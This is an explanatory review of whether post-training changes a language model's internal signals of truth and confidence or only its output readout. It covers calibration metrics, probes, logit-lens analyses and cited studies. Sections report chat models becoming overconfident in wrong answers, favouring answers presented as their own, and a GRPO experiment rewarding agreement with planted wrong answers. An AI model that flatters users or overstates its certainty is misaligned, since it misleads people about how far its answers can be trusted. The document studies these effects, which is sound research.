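# Does reinforcement learning change what a language model represents about truth and uncertainty, or only what it says?

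## What would it mean for training to change only the readout?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers first train the network to predict ordinary text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further on example dialogues, on judgements of which answer is better, and on problems whose answers a program can check. This later training is called *post-training*, and it produces the *chat model* that the public uses.

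A base model's probabilities are often a fair guide to how likely its answers are to be right, at least on multiple-choice questions. Post-training makes models more useful but tends to make these probabilities less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe how instruction tuning and learning from human feedback do this even where accuracy goes up.

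Training may have changed the internal signals that separate right answers from wrong ones, or only the last step, in which the network turns internal vectors into words. If only the last step has changed, the old signals are still there, and someone with access to the network's internals could measure them. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, distinguishes what a model represents from how that representation is read out into an answer. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning, and notes that studies of outputs don't show whether the internal signals changed.

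*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that tuning updates the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a detachable layer on top. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that roughly 98 per cent of the parameters had changed in tuned variants of one model, Qwen3-14B. The question is therefore whether the same internal state still represents the same thing after those changes.

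### From a question to a probability

Suppose the prompt is "Did Marie Curie win two Nobel Prizes? Answer yes or no." The correct answer is yes. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers for each. The vectors pass through a series of layers, several dozen in most models. Each layer has an attention block, which can bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds the blocks' outputs to the vector it received. This running sum is the *residual stream*, and its values at one layer and one token are the *activations* at that point.

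Attention never looks ahead. The name "Marie Curie" can therefore influence the answer only through the tokens that come after it, and the answer itself comes from the last position after the last layer. The network rescales the vector at that point to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Each row gives one score, or *logit*. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that they become probabilities. For the two answers here, with h for the normalised vector and w for the rows of the matrix, this comes to

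log [ P(yes) / P(no) ] = (w_yes − w_no) · h

All other tokens drop out of the ratio. This is useful because base models often spread their probability over continuations other than "yes" and "no". In Laubrock's tests on true-or-false questions, the base versions of Google's Gemma 3 put only 18 to 32 per cent of their probability on the two answer words.

Strictly, the *readout* is only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, but many writers also include the last few layers. The difference matters for the "entropy neurons" found in some models, which Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, describe as neurons with large weights and almost no direct effect on the ranking of tokens. These neurons are in the last layer, outside the strict readout, but they act through the final normalisation. They change the size of the vector being normalised, which shrinks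 all the token scores together, much as raising the temperature would.

### The stages of post-training

The first stage is usually *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the network keeps learning to predict the next token, now on prompts paired with good responses. *Preference training* follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of which answer is better, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarises it, trains directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, without a reward model. *Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule, such as a program that compares a final number with the known solution.

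*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented family of models in which a base model goes through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. It also describes a line of models that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. That line is useful here because a difference between a base model and its usual chat version may come from the earlier tuning stages rather than from reinforcement learning.

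### Probes, ranking and calibration

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. To build one for truth, Du and colleagues take the average activation over true statements at one layer and subtract the average over false ones. The difference, t, is a direction in activation space. For a new statement with activation h, the probe computes σ(h · t), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher counts the statement as true if the result is above a *cutoff*, commonly 0.5.

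How well a score ranks cases is separate from where its cutoff lies. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, though the share of cases above the cutoff may change completely. Psychologists call the ranking ability sensitivity and the cutoff the criterion. Laubrock uses these terms to point out that a bias towards one answer moves the criterion but cannot make a model rank the cases worse than chance.

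A model is *calibrated* if, among the answers to which it gives probability p, a fraction p is right. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. A well-calibrated model can still rank its answers poorly. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, a model that gives every answer 0.7 and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the mistakes.

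### What a reward does to a probability

Reinforcement learning on language models usually pursues two aims at once: earn a high reward, and stay close to the model one started from. In the notation of Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[ r(y | x) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is the prompt, y an answer that π produces, r its reward and π_ref the starting model (below, for simplicity, the base model). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers of π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of parting. RLHF and RLVR share this form and differ only in where the reward comes from.

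The problem has an exact solution. Set the derivative for each answer to zero, with the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and log(π/π_ref) comes out as r/β plus a constant that is the same for all answers to that prompt. Hence

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(y | x) / β )

The tuned probability is proportional to the base probability times exp(reward/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as keeping the base policy and tilting it exponentially. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and says that work on language models largely rediscovered it.

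In the Marie Curie example, suppose the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, "yes" receives 1 unit more reward than "no", and β is 0.5. The reward multiplies the initial odds of 1.5 by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39. The new odds are roughly 11.1 to 1, a probability of about 0.92 for "yes". Equivalently, the reward adds 2 to the log-odds, raising them from about 0.41 to 2.41. With β = 2, the tuned probability would be only 0.71, and with β = 0.1 it would exceed 0.9999.

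The calculation is the same whether "yes" earns more because a program checked the fact or because human raters like agreeable answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The algebra is right, but when the reward comes from raters' taste for agreement, it is not evidence about Nobel Prizes, so the "posterior" is not a degree of belief in the proposition.

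Suppose the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on each of a hundred questions, and "yes" is correct for sixty of them. The calibration error is zero. If training then favours "yes" on all of them as above, the model gives "yes" 0.92 each time, but "yes" is still correct for only sixty, so the error is 0.32. If the questions had started at different probabilities, adding the same constant to their log-odds would have kept them in the same order, so the AUROC of P(yes) would not have changed.

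As Fan says, practical algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimise substitutes for the objective, and they may not reach the optimum. If they did, anyone who knew the reward difference and β could recover the base model's odds exactly by dividing 11.1 by 7.39. Most answers are also longer than one token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the token-by-token version, which replaces the reward with a value: β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible continuations. With β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, a token after which the base model would succeed half the time gains a factor of about 2.6 over one after which it would succeed one time in ten. A token's probability after tuning therefore reflects both how likely the base model was to produce it and how well the answers that follow it tend to score.

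### Three routes from 0.6 to 0.92

The log-odds of "yes" have to rise by 2. One way is to change only the unembedding, by adding a constant of 2 to the score for "yes". Every activation in the network stays the same, so the change is in the strict readout.

The last layers could instead add a vector δ to the residual stream such that (w_yes − w_no) · δ = 2, ignoring the rescaling. This leaves the matrix and the middle of the network unchanged, so people who use "readout" loosely would still say that only the readout has changed.

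Training may instead change the model's internal representation of the answer, earlier in the network. Suppose that by the middle layers the activations carry a score for the answer "yes", which later layers pass on unchanged. In the base model the score is 0.41. If training alters the early layers so that the score becomes 2.41, the later layers and the unembedding can work as before, and the model will give "yes" a probability of 0.92.

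An observer who sees only the 0.92 cannot tell these routes apart, but answers to many questions narrow the possibilities. Suppose that training had multiplied the log-odds by about 5.9 instead of adding 2. The Curie question would again land on 0.92, but a question on which the base model gave "yes" 0.4 would fall to 0.08, whereas adding 2 would raise it to 0.83. Outputs can therefore show whether the log-odds were shifted or scaled, but not at which layer the change arose. The simplest explanation, a constant added in the unembedding, is also limited, because a checker rewards "yes" on some questions and "no" on others, while a constant shifts every question the same way. On a new question that no checker has scored, any push in the right direction has to come from something in the activations.

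The evidence for each route is partial. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* reports that the largest weight change in the output matrix was slightly greater after reinforcement learning than after one form of supervised fine-tuning, and takes this as support for the view that reinforcement learning mainly reshapes the output layer. That support is weak, because the largest change in a single weight does not measure any effect on answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed set of features (directions that a separate network had learned from the activations) through 13 checkpoints of a GRPO run. The largest change in a feature's mean activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. Training therefore seems to have changed the later layer more, but activations often grow with depth, so part of the difference may reflect their larger scale.

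Laubrock went further by swapping parts between models. His main task was to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the sensitivity of the answers on textbook summaries by 0.38 in OLMo 2 and by 0.47 in Apertus, on a scale where zero is chance. He then built hybrids that took all their layers from one version of a model and only the final normalisation and output matrix from the other, as well as hybrids that exchanged only the embedding. In 15 of 16 such checks, the result stayed within 0.05 of the version that supplied the layers. But exchanging the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers was enough to restore the base model's ranking of the summaries. This is evidence against the strict readout account and for an earlier change. However, sensitivity measures only ranking, so the test would have missed a constant added at the unembedding. The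 training stage was also supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

### Four tests of a surviving signal

To claim that an internal signal survived training can mean several things, and a signal may pass one test and fail the next.

*Separability*, the weakest requirement, is that a refit probe can still separate the cases. To test this, the researcher trains a new probe on the tuned model's activations and compares its AUROC on fresh items with that of a probe trained the same way on the base model. The test is sometimes easy to pass. In Laubrock's authorship task, classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so a successful probe there need not have detected anything beyond word frequencies.

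The test of *direction* uses a frozen probe, which is fitted on the model before training and applied unchanged afterwards. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared frozen and refit probes that decoded which task belongs to which item in a list. Over a GRPO run, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refit probe's fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Accuracy also depends on the probe's offsets, so a purer test of direction uses only the probe's ranking of examples, or first standardises each model's activations by their own mean and spread, as Laubrock does.

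A frozen probe can rank statements perfectly and still give the wrong numbers, so *scale* needs its own test of whether the old cutoff and units still hold. If training shifts every activation along the probe's direction so that all its logits rise by 2, the AUROC does not change. But a statement that the probe used to give a probability of 0.6 now gets 0.92, and many false statements cross the cutoff. Training may also change the distance between the true and false groups. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measures this as the distance between the group averages after training divided by the distance before. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distance for several concepts related to alignment, while RLVR tended to preserve it. A ratio of 1 does not show that the direction is unchanged, since two groups can rotate together and stay equally far apart.

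The hardest test is whether the model still uses the signal in the same way, because information that a probe can decode may play no part in the answer. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", Laubrock's probes separated true from false perfectly in Apertus both before and after supervised fine-tuning. But the base model's answers ranked the same statements worse than chance, and the tuned model's answers ranked them perfectly.

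A gap between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers also doesn't show where the fault is. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Suppose the right answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final activation equals Z, and the scores for answers 0 and 1 are 0 and Z − 2. Answer 0 always has the higher score, so the model is wrong half the time, while a probe of the activation is always right. But Z can still be recovered from the scores, because the second score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1.

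Testing whether a model uses the direction t requires an intervention. In *steering*, a researcher adds a multiple of t to the activations and measures how much the answer changes. Du and colleagues steer tuned models with directions from both the base model and the tuned models themselves. The comparison should use log-odds, because the same small change in log-odds changes a probability of 0.92 only about a third as much as a probability of 0.6.

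For the Curie question, the test results depend on the kind of change. Adding a constant at the unembedding raises the output from 0.6 to 0.92 but passes all four tests at every layer. A uniform shift in the activations leaves separability and direction intact, but if it has some component along the probe's direction, it fails the scale test from the layer where it enters onwards. If later layers multiply an unchanged mid-network score by 5.9, every probe in the middle of the network gives the same reading as before. Only steering reveals this change, because the same push now moves the log-odds almost six times as far.

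## How do output probabilities change after post-training?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known plots of this change. They compare GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. The expected calibration error rose about tenfold, from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after.

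In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found similar miscalibration in a model trained with RLHF. They largely restored its calibration by dividing its token scores by 2.5 before the softmax, and the same number worked for all their tests. This suggests that training had mainly inflated the model's confidence, without much changing which answers received more confidence than others. It is less clear that the same holds for newer models, or for reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check.

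### Lost scale and lost ranking

The 2.5 is a *temperature*. For a question with two possible answers, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T. In the Marie Curie example, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the tuned model's log-odds from 2.41 to 0.96 and its probability of "yes" from 0.92 to 0.72. Every other answer's probability also moves towards 0.5, but the ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same. Corrections that preserve the ranking of the scores are called *monotone*.

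Suppose a base model answers 200 yes-or-no questions. It has a confidence of 0.60 in 100 of its answers, of which 60 are right, and 0.90 in the other 100, of which 90 are right. The table shows two ways training could disrupt this match between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Less confident half | More confident half | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 (60% right) | 0.90 (90% right) | 0 | 0.70 |
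| Scale changed | 0.73 (60% right) | 0.996 (90% right) | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Scale changed, then temperature 2.5 | 0.60 (60% right) | 0.90 (90% right) | 0 | 0.70 |
| Ranking lost | 0.73 (75% right) | 0.996 (75% right) | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Ranking lost, then Platt scaling | 0.75 (75% right) | 0.75 (75% right) | 0 | 0.50 |

If training only multiplies the log-odds by 2.5, a temperature of 2.5 reverses the change exactly. If the ranking is lost, the model still reports two levels of confidence, each for half of its answers, but the two halves are right equally often. *Platt scaling*, which fits a logistic curve with a slope and an offset, can still bring the calibration error back to zero by giving every answer a confidence of 0.75. A low calibration error after Platt scaling is therefore not evidence that the ranking survived.

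Results close to the bottom row occur in practice. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) had the model CodeLlama write programs for 378 short tasks and tested the programs. They used the average probability of a program's tokens as a forecast of whether it would pass. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.459. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.248, the same score as forecasting the overall pass rate of 46 per cent for every program.

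Temperature scaling has no offset, so it is a stricter test than Platt scaling. If a single temperature restores calibration and the confidences still vary widely, the more confident answers must be right more often. Kadavath and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that post-training preserved much of the ranking in their model.

However, a temperature can't undo every change that leaves the ranking intact. For example, only a correction with an offset can undo the constant shift towards "yes" described earlier. With more than two options, a temperature can also change how answers to different questions rank by probability. An answer with a score of 1 against a single alternative at 0 has a probability of 0.73, and an answer with a score of 2.2 against three alternatives at 0 has a probability of 0.75. At a temperature of 2.5, these probabilities become 0.60 and 0.45.

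### Base models and their chat versions

Newer models also lose calibration in post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and chat models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They ran each chat model with and without its *chat template*, the markers that divide a text into turns of user and assistant. The mean calibration error was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the chat models without the template and 0.220 with it. So about five sixths of the increase came from the change in weights and the rest from the chat format. Mean accuracy rose from 68 to 73 per cent.

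The size of the effect varied widely. The error of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.057 to 0.109, and that of Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.421. Gemma answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, so its error would be about 0.42 if it were nearly certain of every answer. Most of the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/285, so the test may have had only 285 questions, five from each of the 57 subjects. With so few questions, chance could easily move a model's accuracy by two or three percentage points, but it could not explain an increase in error as large as Gemma's.

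Each pair spans the whole of post-training, so the comparison can't show which stage made the calibration error and Brier score worse. It also can't show whether the ranking of answers by confidence changed, because both measures can get worse when only the scale of the confidences has changed. For example, Gemma's confidences could all lie between 0.99 and 0.99999 and still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

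Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a chat model's confidence in an answer depends on who gives it. They showed the models a question with an answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. They put the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They did this for all four options, so most of the answers attributed to the model were ones it would not have chosen.

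The models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. Measured by the probability of the word "true", their confidence was 0.158 higher on average (0.076 in GPT-5.2), and their calibration error was 0.098 higher. When they had to choose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference in confidence was 0.268. Confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100 per cent, but the total averaged 198 to 315 per cent for the models' own answers and 135 to 243 per cent for the user's, depending on the method.

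Sycophancy would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat their own generation process as reliable, as if they would have answered differently had they been unsure. Some of the gap may come from wording, because the prompts that asked for a percentage used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. But the weights, the question and the proposed answer were the same in both cases. A single temperature can't remove this kind of gap, because the right correction depends on whether the answer appears in the user's turn or the model's.

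### Reinforcement learning with a checker

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR. The version they used had apparently already been post-trained, so the experiment measures what GRPO adds to a chat model. Over about 120 steps, the model's average confidence, computed from its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

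Accuracy also rose, from an average of 49 to 60 per cent across five maths benchmarks. As a result, the mean calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.263. Ma and colleagues also report a measure of overconfidence that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, and this rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their definition, this measure can never be larger than the ordinary calibration error, but in their results it often is, so these figures need some caution.

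The ranking got slightly worse in maths, where the AUROC fell on four of the five benchmarks and its mean went from 0.776 to 0.749. Some of these changes are too small to mean much, such as the fall from 0.750 to 0.736 on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. In a separate run on programming tasks, GRPO improved the ranking on all three benchmarks, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. The maths model's stated confidence did worse than its token probabilities. Its mean AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, which is close to guessing.

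Ma and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict, from statistics of the generated tokens, which of the GRPO model's answers were right. It reached an AUROC of only 0.642 on AIME 2024, and they conclude that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representation. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the classifier didn't use the model's activations.

Starting from a base model better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) did this with two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. They sampled several answers to each question and used AUROC to measure how reliably right answers had a higher average log-probability per token than wrong answers to the same question. Comparing answers within a question meant that a model couldn't score well just by being more confident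 on easy questions. As GRPO training went on, accuracy rose and AUROC steadily fell. On AIME 2025, the trained model with 1.5 billion parameters ended at 0.63 and the one with 7 billion at 0.54. A change in the scale of the log-probabilities can't explain the fall, because AUROC depends only on their order.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to what GRPO optimizes. To a first approximation, the algorithm takes pairs of right and wrong answers and increases the total difference between their average log-probabilities. That total can rise even when fewer pairs are in the correct order. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.0 in one pair and by 0.1 in another. If training changes these leads to 5.0 and −1.0, the total rises from 1.1 to 4.0, but the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a training objective that gives little weight to pairs that are already far apart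 in the right order. With this objective, the two models reached AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.79 on AIME 2025, and their accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. A model can therefore become more accurate without getting worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

AUROC can fall even when a model has lost no information, because training changes the answers as well as the confidence in them. If training corrected 30 of the 40 mistakes in the less confident half of the base model's answers in the table, but left all the confidences unchanged, both halves would be right 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy would rise from 75 to 90 per cent and AUROC would fall from 0.70 to 0.50, only because training removed the mistakes that were easiest to spot. Comparing answers to the same question reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because only questions with both right and wrong answers count,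 and that set changes as the model improves. A cleaner test would have the model score one fixed set of answers before and after training.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict partly random events, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predicted probabilities overconfident, while two related algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated ones. The cause was a step in which GRPO divides the rewards in each group of sampled answers by their standard deviation. Without this step, GRPO's predictions were well calibrated too.

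A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an experiment succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model predicts success with probability q, raising q slightly gains 1/q per unit when the experiment succeeds and costs 1/(1 − q) when it fails. The average gain is

0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q)

which is zero at q = 0.7, so the reward is highest when the prediction matches the true frequency. Now suppose the model samples a group of similar predictions. The standard deviation of their rewards is proportional to 1/q after a success and to 1/(1 − q) after a failure. Dividing by it cancels both factors, and the average gain becomes proportional to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, whatever the value of q. Training then keeps pushing the prediction up towards 1.

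This can't fully explain the results in maths, because Wang and colleagues' version of GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation and the ranking still got worse. They had also removed the KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the model close to its starting point.

### A reward for agreeing with the user

When the reward comes from people's judgements, it may favour agreement over accuracy. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B on an extreme version of such a reward. The model received 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 for contradicting it, and could earn up to 0.5 more for using confident language. After 750 steps of GRPO, its calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103. If training had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 38 per cent of the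 time.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment found no clear loss of calibration, though it may have been too weak to produce one. Before training, the model corrected the planted mistake in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance limited the effect. The test also used ordinary multiple-choice questions, which contained no user opinion for the model to agree with.

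Sahoo then recalibrated the models on 200 of the questions and tested them on the other 800. The error was 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for a control model given supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, and 0.060 for the original model. Sahoo interprets the gap between the first two as a lasting trace of the sycophantic reward, but the original model's higher error leaves little support for that reading. His recalibration method, *matrix scaling*, also mixes the log-probabilities of the four options, so it can change which option ranks first, and it raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Unlike a temperature, it can't show whether only the scale was wrong.

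### When calibration and ranking move apart

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports a case in which RLHF seems to have improved calibration but left confidence no better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The paper compares Llama-3.1-70B with Nemotron, a version with further RLHF training. It measures confidence in an answer by sampling 16 answers to the question and taking the share that agree with it in meaning. After the further RLHF, the root-mean-square calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, while the AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498 (0.5 is chance).

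The evidence for this is weak. The comparison used only 200 factual questions. If each question counts as one observation and half the answers are right, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.04, and the drop of 0.093 is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference. The pair also may not isolate RLHF, because the figures for Llama-3.1-70B are the same as those in the detailed results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a different model.

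Measuring confidence with 16 samples can also make a change of scale look like a loss of ranking. Suppose the model gives the same answer to one question 98 per cent of the time and the same answer to another question 99.9 per cent of the time. All 16 samples will usually agree for each question, so both answers get a confidence of 1 and the difference between them disappears. This happens more often as training sharpens the output.

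In their main experiment, on 1,500 questions with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Matta and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.825 from agreement between samples, 0.596 from the probability of the word "True", and 0.559 from the model's stated confidence. A poor AUROC for one of these scores therefore doesn't mean that the information is missing from the model's output.

Rathnasuriya and Yang's results show that a code model's overconfidence can grow even as its confidence gets better at ranking passing programs above failing ones. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models on the same 378 tasks, so their results concern instruction tuning, not reinforcement learning by itself. DeepSeek-Coder became more confident in its failing programs, but its AUROC rose from 0.439 to 0.565 (95 per cent confidence interval for the change, 0.045 to 0.209). OpenCoder's average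 confidence in failing programs also rose, from 0.869 to 0.922, with no clear change in AUROC, which went from 0.523 to 0.509 (interval for the change, −0.091 to 0.065).

The base version of DeepSeek-Coder had an AUROC of 0.439, which is worse than chance, because it tended to assign higher confidence to programs that failed. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.561, almost exactly that of the tuned version. The two versions' confidence scores were thus about equally informative, and tuning had mainly reversed their direction. Changing the temperature could not have done this, because it never reverses the order of the scores.

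## Where in the network does the added confidence arise?

A high output probability doesn't show which layer produced it, so researchers have to look at the activations along the way. The usual tool is the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the activation at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. With W for the unembedding matrix and h_ℓ for the activation at layer ℓ, the calculation is

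scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(h_ℓ)

and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. In the typical pattern, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, early layers spread the probability over many tokens and later layers narrow it towards the final answer.

Training can change a model's middle layers without changing the log-odds the lens gives there. The lens uses the unembedding matrix, which fits the vectors of the last layer, and earlier layers may store the same information along other directions. In the Marie Curie example, the middle layers might hold the score for "yes" along a direction u for which (w_yes − w_no) · u = 0, and a late layer might then copy the score to a direction that does affect the output. If training raised the score in the middle layers from 0.41 to 2.41, the lens would still give log-odds of zero there for both models, and the difference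 would appear only after the copying. So if the lens gives the same log-odds for "yes" in the base and chat models up to layer 28 of 32, and different ones after that, training may still have changed the earlier layers.

This problem occurs in real models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, two older language models, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also describes the lens's top predictions in early layers as hard to trust. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that even a token the lens identifies correctly may play no part in the answer, because later layers can overwrite it.

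The *tuned lens* adds a small translation step for each layer, a matrix and an offset, fitted so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final output. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it often finds factual information much earlier than the logit lens does. But when researchers compare two models, it can mislead in the opposite way, by making a change appear too early. Suppose the score in the middle layers is 0.41 in both models, and the chat model's last layers multiply it by 5.9. A tuned lens fitted to the chat model would learn that factor and give about 2.4 in the middle layers. As with probes, the remedy is to fit the lens on the base model and apply it unchanged to the chat model.

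### Confident errors in base and chat models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that the added confidence arises late in the network. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and chat models. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if this mean was at least 0.95.

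| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Share, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

The shares are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers. The base models' answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more were wrong about as often as expected at that level. The chat models gave more answers with this much confidence, and a much larger share of them were wrong.

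The exact counts are doubtful because a breakdown by benchmark in the same paper gives 63 and 1,630 confident errors for Mistral-7B instead of 97 and 1,366. The chat model is also more accurate than the base model in the breakdown, but less accurate in the main results (42 against 52 per cent). Both sets of counts show a large increase in confident errors.

Huang and colleagues also ran three of the chat models without their chat templates. Mistral's confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, compared with 63 for the base model. The share of the increase over the base model that remained without the template was about 51 per cent for Mistral, 34 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 15 per cent for Llama-3-8B. These figures don't support their conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the increase. The prompts also differed, because the base models' prompt contained two worked examples and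 the chat models' bare prompt contained none.

This result also helps locate the source of the added confidence. A chat model uses the same unembedding matrix with and without its template, so the template can affect the answer only through the activations. Therefore, at least in Mistral, much of the excess confidence comes from the layers before the strict readout.

In the Tülu 3 models, which have public checkpoints after each stage of training, the added confidence built up gradually. The base model made 63 confident errors, compared with 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. Over the same stages, the average *margin* between the two highest scores for the first answer token rose from 1.26 to 1.47, 1.78 and 2.02. A margin m makes the top token exp(m) times as likely as the runner-up, so at the average margin the top token was about 3.5 times as likely in the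 base model and about 7.6 times as likely after RLVR. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the first token's distribution became steadily more concentrated during reinforcement learning, mainly because of samples with high rewards.

### The late surge in the margin

Huang and colleagues then used the logit lens to follow confident answers through the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. The margin stayed at or below 0.3 through layer 26, about 85 per cent of the way through the network, then rose above 4.0 within three layers. They conclude that overconfidence emerges only in the late layers.

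However, the analysis included only answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95, from both the base and the chat model. If an answer consists of one token with a probability of 0.95, the runner-up can have at most 0.05, so the margin must be at least log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Such answers must end with a large margin in either model. Right and wrong answers also had the same surge. The surge therefore describes how a confident answer takes shape under the lens, and it can't distinguish a base model from a chat model. Post-training changed how many wrong answers ended up in the confident group. Finding the layer responsible would require following the same questions through both models, whatever the final confidence, and comparing the margins layer by layer.

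The low margins before the surge are also hard to interpret, because one of the paper's two formulas for the lens leaves out the final normalisation. Without it, the short vectors common in early layers produce small margins even when they point clearly towards one token.

Huang and colleagues also recorded the layer from which the top-ranked token stayed the same through to the output. For confident errors in Mistral-7B, this was layer 27.9 on average in the base model and 28.4 in the chat model. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, it was 32.1 and 35.3. So the chat models didn't settle on their wrong answers any earlier than the base models did. The timing is also a weak guide to whether an answer is right. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens on base and chat models and found that wrong answers tended to settle later, but 80 per cent of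 the correlations were below 0.3.

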